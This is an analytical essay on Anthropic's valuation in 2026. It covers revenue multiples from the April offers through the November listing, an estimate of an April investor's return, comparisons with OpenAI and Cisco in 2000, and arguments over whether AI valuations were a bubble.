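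These results would not have disappointed an April bidder. Anthropic booked $28.5 billion of revenue from April to September, nearly as much in six months as the $30 billion annualized figure implied for a full year. A bidder who thought a mature Anthropic would be worth 10 times its revenue needed annual revenue to reach $80 billion to break even, and the run rate passed that level within seven months.

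### The multiple fell, then recovered

The table uses fully diluted valuations throughout. Its last column divides each valuation by four times the revenue of the last completed quarter.

| 2026 | Valuation | Latest run rate | Multiple of run rate | Multiple of last quarter times four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, offers | $800 billion | $30 billion | 26.7 | 42 |
| May, funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 | 51 |
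| August, investors' talk | $2 trillion | $65 billion | 30.8 | 43 |
| November 10, price range | $1.26–1.40 trillion | $81 billion | 15.6–17.3 | 19–21 |
| November 18, listing | $1.52 trillion | $81 billion | 18.7 | 22 |
| Early December, at $119.68 | $2.19 trillion | $81 billion | 27.0 | 32 |

Between the April offers and the listing, the valuation grew by a factor of 1.9 and the run rate by a factor of 2.7, so the multiple of valuation to run rate fell by 30%. One would expect the multiple to fall when growth slows, and higher borrowing costs and the fall in technology stocks presumably contributed.

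The quarterly measure fell by nearly half over the same period, but it rose in May. The last completed quarter was still the one the April bidders could have used, so the measure left out the growth in the unfinished quarter that the May investors were paying for. The run rate is therefore fairer to the May investors.

Dina divided August's $2 trillion by the $47 billion in revenue from May, then the latest figure Anthropic itself had published, and got a multiple of 43. The run rate had already reached $65 billion by August, which lowers the multiple to 31. Either way, investors buying new shares three months later paid far less per dollar of revenue than investors promoting their existing shares had predicted.

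In early December the multiple was back at 27, almost the same as in April. That calculation used revenue from a month earlier, and if the run rate grew by another $10 billion in November, the multiple would be 24. But on the published figures, revenue growth accounts for the whole increase in value up to the listing, and doesn't account for any of the 44% that the shares gained in the two weeks afterward.

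### What an April investor would have gained

If a fund had bought shares in April at a valuation of $800 billion, its gain by the listing would have been less than 90%. The valuation rose 90%, to $1.52 trillion, but some of that increase is cash that later investors paid in.

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. In November it received $91.6 billion from the listing and $26.0 billion from the private sale to suppliers, according to its closing announcement. Subtracting the total of $182.6 billion from its later valuation leaves $1.33 trillion, 67% more than the $800 billion in the April offers.

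But even 67% overstates the April investor's return, because it includes the rise in value of the shares that Anthropic sold in May and the value of new shares that employees had received by November. The investor's return depends only on the price of a share, and it takes some work to calculate because a share cost $589.01 in May and $83 in November.

1. The May valuation of $965 billion divided by $589.01, the price Forge lists, gives 1.64 billion shares.
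2. The November filing implies 18.0 billion shares. Removing the 1.15 billion or so that Anthropic was about to sell leaves 16.9 billion, 10.3 times as many as in May.
3. The likeliest explanation is a ten-for-one stock split, which replaces each share with ten shares worth a tenth as much, plus about 3% of new shares. May's price then becomes $58.90.
4. In April there were between 1.47 billion shares (the February count) and 1.53 billion (the count just before the May round). At $800 billion pre-money, a share would have cost $524 to $545, or $52.40 to $54.50 after the split.
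5. At $83, the investor's gain is 52% to 58%.

If the $800 billion was a post-money figure that included $65 billion of new investment, the April share price would have been lower and the gain would have been 66% to 73%. The split ratio is inferred from the share counts, though a different ratio would be hard to fit to them. The number of shares in April is also an estimate. A range of 50% to 75% for the gain covers most of this uncertainty.

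Mixing share counts would give a much less accurate answer. Comparing the fully diluted $800 billion with the $1.1 trillion value of Anthropic's outstanding shares at the listing gives a gain of less than 40%, even before subtracting any new money.

The general market doesn't seem to have contributed much to the gain. Stan reports that US stock indexes were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, so they had probably returned to roughly their mid-April levels. The size of the gain depends more on which date's share price is used. On the pre-money assumption, the same investor would have been ahead by 36% to 41% at the low of $73.85 and by 120% to 128% at $119.68. Any of these would be a very good return for less than eight months, but a fund that couldn't sell yet had only a paper gain.

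### OpenAI by December

OpenAI's run rate had risen from $25 billion in April to about $50 billion. According to a summary on EconoTimes, however, it was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's internal projections. In the third quarter OpenAI took in $10 billion against Anthropic's $17 billion. Its operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, which works out at about $13.6 billion, although differences in accounting limit that comparison.

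Anthropic and OpenAI had both given regulators confidential draft prospectuses by the time PitchBook (2026) published its June note on Anthropic. OpenAI was still private in November, when Dina described it as raising $30 billion in what was expected to be its last private round. Parekh thought it could list in 2027.

EconoTimes gives OpenAI's latest valuation target as $1.25 trillion and says the company had already lowered it. By December, investors were trading Anthropic's shares every day, while OpenAI's figure was only the valuation it was seeking. Their positions were reversed in April, when OpenAI had completed a round and Anthropic had only offers.

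| | OpenAI's target | Anthropic at the listing | Anthropic in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.52 trillion | $2.19 trillion |
| Multiple of reported run rate | 25.0 | 18.7 | 27.0 |
| Multiple of third quarter times four | 31 | 22 | 32 |
| Multiple of run rate, both counting cloud sales gross | 17.9 | 18.7 | 27.0 |

In April OpenAI's multiple was 28% higher than Anthropic's. At the listing price it was 34% higher, even though OpenAI's run rate had stopped growing while Anthropic's rose by $10 billion in October. As in April, a change of accounting method can remove the difference. The last row uses $70 billion for OpenAI, the figure it gave investors in September as the equivalent of its own $50 billion under Anthropic's method. With that figure, OpenAI was slightly cheaper than Anthropic at the listing. If we instead subtract the cloud partners' estimated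 share from Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic's multiple rises to 20.3, and OpenAI's is still higher.

OpenAI's potential investors can now use Anthropic's share price as a comparison, but that price is unstable. At Anthropic's listing multiple, OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue would value it at about $940 billion, well short of the $1.25 trillion target. At the early December multiple, it would be worth $1.35 trillion. An investor using this comparison could have reached opposite conclusions about the target two weeks apart, with no new information about OpenAI.

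### What a higher price can show

Other investors were willing to pay more than the April bidders offered, so Anthropic did well to wait. Selling $65 billion of shares at $800 billion pre-money would have diluted existing shareholders by 7.5%. The actual sale at $900 billion diluted them by 6.7%. The difference was worth about $11 billion at the listing price.

The $83 price is also better evidence than the April offers of what informed investors thought. There were many more buyers, they had seen several years of accounts and a long list of risks, and they actually paid.

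But investors can make money on a share that was overpriced when they bought it. Suppose all the cash a company will ever produce is worth $500 billion today. One fund buys in at a valuation of $800 billion and sells to another at $1.5 trillion. The first fund nearly doubles its money, even though both prices are too high. Its profit comes from the second fund, which will lose most of what it paid unless it finds another buyer willing to overpay. We can't tell from Anthropic's share price whether this is happening, because the listing price, like the April offers, depended on forecasts of the 2030s.

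Revenue since April is more useful because it doesn't depend on what anyone will pay for the shares. Under the stricter of the earlier calculations, an $800 billion price required revenue of $314 billion to $367 billion in 2030, or growth of 74% to 80% a year from the April run rate. Reaching that revenue from October's $81 billion requires growth of 45% to 51% a year, which makes the April price considerably easier to defend.

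By the same method, the listing price requires roughly $600 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030, or growth of 72% to 80% a year from October. Buyers in November therefore needed about the same growth rate as the April bidders did, but from a business 2.7 times as large. At $119.68 a share, the required growth is above 90% a year.

All of these figures assume that Anthropic eventually turns 30 to 35% of its revenue into free cash flow. The months after April provided much less evidence about that assumption, because the company made an operating profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third.

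## Arguments over whether these valuations are a bubble

A bubble is a price above what expected future cash flows support, sustained by buyers who expect to resell at a higher price. These buyers can doubt the company's future profits and still buy. Shares can also be overpriced without a bubble, for example if investors overestimate Anthropic's profits but would be content to hold the shares for twenty years to collect them.

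A high revenue multiple doesn't prove a bubble. In March 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, 78 times its latest quarterly revenue, annualized. That valuation was less than twice the $35.3 billion of revenue Anthropic booked from October 2025 to September 2026.

A later fall in price wouldn't prove that these valuations were a bubble, because prices also fall for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows* (Damodaran, 2026) reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.75% to 5.29% during September 2026. Raising a 12% discount rate by the same 0.54 percentage points takes about 7.5% off the value of a company whose profits are four years away, even if everyone expects the same profits as before. Forced selling can also lower prices. *Markets in Focus* (MSCI, 2026) describes how hedge funds with concentrated AI positions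 suffered sharp losses that summer as they cut their borrowing, while the underlying story about AI was largely unchanged.

### Three tests

Better evidence comes from how the price rose and who was paying:

1. Did the price outrun revenue? If a company's value rises tenfold while its sales double, buyers are mostly paying for higher hopes.
2. Did buyers rely on reselling? The warning sign is a purchase that makes sense only if someone later pays a higher multiple.
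3. Did demand depend on investors' own money? Sales to a company's shareholders, or to startups living on venture capital, can vanish when the investing stops.

The April offers valued Anthropic at about the same multiple of its revenue as in February, and at a much lower multiple than a year earlier. This counts against a bubble, but only weakly if the revenue turns out to be temporary.

Reselling is much harder to judge. Venture funds eventually have to return money to their backers, so a plan to sell is not suspicious in itself. Suppose two funds buy at 27 times revenue, and both expect to make about 48%. One thinks revenue will quadruple while the multiple falls to 10, so it is relying on Anthropic's customers for its profit. The other expects no growth but thinks the stock market will pay 40 times revenue, so it is relying on the next buyer to pay more. Some traders that spring sounded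 like the second fund, including those betting that Anthropic's valuation would catch up with OpenAI's. Outsiders can't tell which kind of investor the April bidders were.

Purchases by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all investors in Anthropic, for their own use can't have exceeded about a quarter of its 2026 revenue, and its operations were bringing in cash. A bubble in Anthropic's sales is therefore unlikely, unless a large share of its other customers were startups spending venture capital, which no published figure rules out.

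### Growth without precedent

The case for the April price starts with customer demand. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter post for the research institute Epoch AI, combines the revenue run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

Adding the two companies' revenue together cancels out any that one took from the other, so the total would have stayed flat if Anthropic had grown only by luring away OpenAI's customers. But it rose by $75 billion, of which Anthropic contributed about $56 billion and OpenAI about $19 billion. According to Anthropic's retention figures, existing customers were also spending far more each year.

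In April, Axios searched for a company in any industry or era that had grown as fast as Anthropic at its size without acquisitions, and found none. Zoom roughly quadrupled its revenue during the pandemic, but from a much smaller base. The data company Snowflake, a model of fast growth when it listed, took a decade to reach $1 billion of revenue, while Anthropic took about three years.

That record is also a reason for doubt. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, and the April price required growth of 74% to 80% a year until 2030. If no company has grown this way before, investors have no past cases from which to estimate the odds. The recent pace also can't last long. If the two labs' revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, a calculation You and Bye offer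 as an illustration of the growth rate rather than a forecast.

They describe how growth usually fades, from tripling to doubling, then to 50% a year, and then to the 20–30% of mature technology giants. Anthropic was on course to end 2026 with a run rate of about $100 billion. The first row below shows its run rate if it follows that pattern from doubling onward, with 25% as the final rate. The second row skips the doubling.

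| Run rate at year-end, in billions | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual slowdown | $100 | $200 | $300 | $375 | $469 |
| Abrupt slowdown | $100 | $150 | $188 | $234 | $293 |

2030 revenue would be about $420 billion in the first case and $265 billion in the second. Under the stricter calculation, an $800 billion price requires $314 billion to $367 billion. Whether the April price was justified on that calculation therefore depends on one year of doubling. Neither case reaches the $600 billion or more that the listing price required, so the base rate is a much stronger argument against the later prices than against the April offers.

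You and Bye also give a reason to expect an abrupt slowdown. The 2026 surge may have come from a single advance, when coding agents became good enough to rely on. Similarly, after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then dropped to threefold. Whether revenue keeps multiplying depends on how many such advances remain, and whether each brings in new kinds of work or only spreads the existing product to customers who are slower to adopt it.

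Growth slowed after August. At the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion and OpenAI's about $50 billion. Their combined total of $131 billion was up 25% from August, or 8% to 12% a month, down from at least 17% a month earlier in the year. Over a full year, that pace would still multiply revenue by 2.5 to 3.9, a little less than in 2024 and 2025. So far the figures fit the end of a spurt better than the end of the boom, although OpenAI's run rate then stayed flat through November.

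### Are the models interchangeable?

In 2023 a Google employee wrote a memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is whatever stops competitors from taking a company's profits. *The moat is moot*, a blog post by Nicolas (2026), says the claim in the memo's title has since become the main argument against AI labs' valuations. The post sets out the critics' evidence, then disputes their conclusion.

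The price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $60 in 2021 and 6 cents in 2024. At that rate, a job that brings a lab $10 this year will bring in $1 next year and 10 cents the year after. To keep its revenue steady, the lab has to sell ten times as many jobs each year or find new work that cheap models can't do.

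Much of the pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2026 the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, open models' share of tokens passed 50% in April 2026, the month of the offers. It peaked at 79% in July and has stayed above 60% since.

ION Analytics' *Anthropic's record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) adds that customers' finance chiefs may decide AI saves less than it costs and move routine work to cheaper models. The article points to early signs of a price war. In June Alphabet cut a monthly subscription from $7.99 to $4.99, and later temporarily halved what developers pay for one of its coding models. Anthropic's compute contracts would make a price war more painful, because it can't cut those payments to match lower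 prices.

If all this is right, bidders needed some other reason to value Anthropic at $800 billion, and critics suggest the fear of missing out. Fund managers have a motive to buy at a price they privately think too high, because a loss on Anthropic would be shared by many of their competitors, while a manager who turned it down would have to explain to clients why those competitors' returns were better. The European Central Bank believed in November 2025 that this fear was inflating the share prices of US technology giants, although it did not call the market a bubble, according to Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs, ECB confident*. Its warning concerned listed companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet, so it is only indirect evidence about buyers of Anthropic's shares.

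Nicolas replies that customers keep paying extra for the newest models. On OpenRouter in October 2026, a million tokens cost an average of 52 cents from closed models and 8.4 cents from open ones. Closed models supplied three in ten tokens but accounted for 72% of spending. Anthropic and OpenAI typically released a new product every eight weeks, so by the time open models caught up with one, the labs were selling the next. Nicolas also points out that closed models cost 4.3 times as much as open ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October.

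The same figures can also be read less favorably. In January, closed models supplied 68% of paid tokens at $1.21 per million, or about 90% of spending. By October, their share of spending had dropped to 72%, and their average price had fallen by more than half. Total use of OpenRouter would have had to grow more than fivefold in those nine months to keep spending on closed models level. The rising premium for closed models may also come from a change in the mix of work. If developers move their easy jobs to open models and keep the hardest for Claude, the average price of closed tokens rises relative to open ones, even if no model has become harder to replace.

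OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around on price, so they are probably less loyal than a bank or an insurer. Nicolas estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of businesses' AI spending, up from 67% a year earlier. Anthropic's gross margin is also too high for a seller of interchangeable goods, which weakens the claim that it sells a commodity. Nicolas puts that margin at about 85% for January to September 2026, and one analyst who counted cloud partners' commissions and the compute for free users as direct costs still got about 65%.

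But gross margin leaves out the cost of training the next model, and Anthropic needs new models to stay four months ahead. The critics are probably right that any single model loses its value quickly. If so, the valuation depends on whether Anthropic can keep paying for each new model with the profits from the last, which it has done for only a few quarters.

### Cisco in 2000

Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, at about $555 billion. That was 29 times its revenue of $18.9 billion for the fiscal year that ended in July, close to the multiple of 27 in Anthropic's April offers. Cisco made a profit of $2.7 billion that year, and its revenue grew by more than half. Its shareholders were also right that internet traffic would grow enormously.

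Revenue rose to $22.3 billion the next year and then fell to $18.9 billion in 2002. The shares lost 80% of their value after the peak, as Fortune (2025) noted when comparing that boom with the present one. Revenue in 2002 was the same as in 2000, so the whole loss came from the multiple, which fell from 29 to about 6.

Cisco then recovered, and its revenue reached $40 billion in 2010 and about $57 billion in 2025, but its shares did not close above their 2000 peak until December 2025. Even with the dividends Cisco has paid since 2011, someone who bought at the peak earned less than 2% a year for more than 25 years.

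The reverse calculation used earlier for Anthropic would have suggested that Cisco was overpriced in 2000. Assuming a 12% return, 3% long-run growth and a four-year wait, Cisco's $555 billion valuation required about $76 billion of free cash flow in 2004. Its total revenue that year was $22 billion.

| | Cisco, March 2000 | Anthropic, April 2026 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $555 billion | $800 billion |
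| Revenue used | $18.9 billion (fiscal year) | $30 billion (run rate) |
| Multiple | 29 | 27 |
| Latest growth | up by more than half in a year | quarterly revenue up more than twelvefold in a year |
| Profit or loss | $2.7 billion profit in a year | $1.7 billion operating loss in a quarter |

Cisco's value clearly grew faster than its revenue. In July 1998 the company was worth about $100 billion, 12 times its revenue of $8.5 billion for that fiscal year. By March 2000 its value had risen about 5.5-fold and its revenue 2.2-fold. Anthropic's ratio of value to revenue fell in the year before the April offers. Cisco also depended more on investors' money than Anthropic does, because many of its customers were young telecom companies spending borrowed money, some of which the equipment makers had lent them.

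The comparison with Cisco is valid in that Anthropic's multiple could also fall sharply. If it fell from 27 times revenue to 6, as Cisco's did, revenue would have to reach about $133 billion for an April investor to break even, ignoring new shares. Anthropic's revenue was $81 billion in October, most of the way there after seven months, while Cisco took about 25 years to triple its revenue. An investor who paid early December's price of $119.68 a share would need revenue of about $365 billion to break even at the same multiple, so a fall like Cisco's is a greater risk for that buyer.

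Anthropic's costs are less like Cisco's than like those of the telecom companies that laid cables across the United States before the customers had arrived. Cisco sold equipment and could cut production when orders stopped, but Anthropic has promised to pay for computing capacity years in advance. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond on the telecom boom. Demand eventually caught up with the networks, but by then many of the companies that had built them were bankrupt.

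### Warnings from central banks

The Bank of England has warned about share prices repeatedly since the autumn of 2025. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* concluded that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that share valuations "appear stretched" on a number of measures. That December, the Bank singled out companies focused on AI as "particularly stretched", according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

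The European Central Bank warned in May 2026 that large AI companies might be overvalued (Ara, *The ECB warns of the AI bubble*, 2026). In August, ECB experts predicted a correction in US technology shares in a post on the bank's blog (Ara, *ECB experts warn that the AI bubble is close to bursting*, 2026).

These institutions also acknowledged that the prices might be justified. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025), a short staff analysis, accepted that AI could transform the economy, which might justify the prices. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from July, found that strong long-term earnings forecasts supported AI companies' share prices, but called those forecasts highly uncertain. The forecasts depend on suppliers being able to deliver the chips and electricity, lenders continuing to lend, and businesses adopting AI quickly.

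The July report also suggests that AI was only part of the reason prices were high. One of its measures compares the earnings that US shares offer, averaged over several years, with the return on government bonds. The gap had narrowed almost to its level in the dot-com bubble. Even without the 30 stocks most affected by AI, it was around its narrowest since 2007. Investors were paying a lot for most kinds of American companies, which would have made $800 billion for Anthropic look more normal than it might have in a cheaper market.

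The Bank's staff tested what would happen if US shares fell by 45% over six quarters because investors lost faith in AI's profits. UK output would be 2.2% lower, and the country's banks would survive. The exercise is not a forecast. A central bank has to worry about unlikely events that would do great damage, so it can reasonably warn of a fall it doesn't expect.

Such warnings are also a poor guide to timing. An index of US-listed chipmakers rose by 97% in the first half of 2026, after the Bank had already called AI shares stretched. Anyone who sold because of that warning missed the gain, much of which survived the later fall. None of the warnings included an analysis of the price of Anthropic, which was still private, so they add little to what the revenue multiple and the reverse calculation show about it.

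Over 2026 the Bank of England's concern shifted toward debt. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said on October 1 that "not everybody always wins", and the Bank counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued so far that year, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. By late November it estimated that the big cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Debt makes a bubble more dangerous because losses spread to lenders who own no shares.

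### What fell in November

In the sell-off that followed the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on November 5, as investors worried that newly elected Democrats would slow the construction of data centers. The losses were very uneven, as figures in The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) show:

| Kind of company | Fall on November 5 |
|---|---|
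| Chipmakers | AMD 17%, Nvidia 9% |
| Smaller companies that rent out AI computing | Nebius 15%, CoreWeave 10% |
| Cloud giants | Microsoft 3.6%, Amazon 2.2%, Alphabet 2.2% |

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. That would immediately hurt chipmakers by reducing chip orders, and it would hurt companies like CoreWeave even more if they had borrowed to build. Insuring CoreWeave's five-year debt against default cost a record 12.7% a year that day. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money in a default, that price implies roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year.

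If investors had stopped believing that people want AI, shares in Amazon and Alphabet would probably have fallen further, since both companies sell AI services and own big stakes in Anthropic. But both also have large, profitable businesses that don't depend on AI, so their shares would probably have held up better anyway. The pattern is therefore good evidence that investors were worried about construction and borrowing, but only weak evidence that demand for AI was sound.

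The selling resumed two weeks later. The Nasdaq fell about 10% in the week of Anthropic's listing, its worst week since 2020. IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares lost 8% on their second day. By November 20 the Nasdaq was down 17.9% from its October 6 record and Nvidia was down 47.5%, according to figures in Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, but its chief executive had resigned and regulators were reportedly looking into its accounts.

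Croucher interprets the fall as a reaction to how companies pay for AI rather than to the technology. Cheap money had run out, and free cash flow at most of the big US cloud companies had turned negative during the year. That explanation fits the pattern of November 5 well but Nvidia's later losses less well, because so much of the bad news concerned one company. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had made the price moves larger by cutting their borrowing. Prices then partly recovered, and Anthropic's shares reached a record in early December. Prices can also rally strongly while a bubble is bursting, so neither the fall nor the recovery settles whether these valuations are a bubble.

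### An overbuilt sector with some sound companies

Much of the public argument treats AI as one investment that is either a bubble or not. Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, published four days after the first November fall, instead divides the business into four groups:

- Suppliers, such as Nvidia, sell the chips, electrical equipment and power.
- Builders, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and CoreWeave, pay for the data centers.
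- Product firms, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, rent that capacity and sell AI to users.
- Customers pay for the products, and all the other groups ultimately depend on them.

The largest US technology companies are investing mostly for AI customers they don't have yet. Damodaran estimates that customers spend about $250 billion a year on AI products in total. The European Central Bank cites forecasts that these companies' cumulative capital spending will reach about $5.5 trillion by 2030, 22 times that annual figure.

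In the meantime, construction raises reported profits. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of chips that it expects to last five years. The chipmaker spent $40 making them, so it reports a $60 profit immediately. The cloud company spreads the $100 over five years, so it reports only $20 of cost in the first. Together they report $40 of extra profit that year, before any customer has paid for AI. The cloud company reports the other $80 over the next four years, and if customers never come, the two companies will have lost $40 between them.

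Damodaran argues that this effect raised US companies' total earnings and supported share prices while interest rates were rising. It also weakens the common argument that strong earnings justify the market's prices, because some of those earnings would disappear if construction stopped. Nvidia is far more exposed to that risk than Anthropic, whose revenue comes from people using the finished product.

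A sector can be overpriced as a whole while one company in it is a bargain. Suppose the market for AI models will support $2 trillion of company value, and investors value five labs at $800 billion each. The combined valuation is $4 trillion, twice what the labs are worth together. If one lab ends up with the whole market, its shareholders end up with 2.5 times their money, and shareholders in the other four lose everything. An investor in April could therefore have believed that AI shares were in a bubble and still have offered to invest in Anthropic, if they had some reason to think it would win.

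Damodaran's choices fit this middle position. He sold the last of his Nvidia shares earlier in 2026, though he admits that selling gradually over three years cost him money, and in October he valued Anthropic at close to what it listed for. He suggests that the November fall may show investors starting to distinguish between the groups, but the numbers only partly support this. Amazon and CoreWeave are both builders, yet CoreWeave fell more than four times as far on November 5, so investors seem to have cared more about whether a company had borrowed than about which group it belonged to.

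Overbuilding would hurt the companies that build data centers but help labs that need to rent more capacity. If data centers stand half empty in 2029, renting them will become cheaper. Anthropic would gain less from this than its competitors, because it has already agreed to buy so much capacity under contracts that run into the 2030s. Those contracts would be worth most if local opposition delayed construction and capacity stayed scarce, provided Anthropic's own suppliers still built what they had promised.
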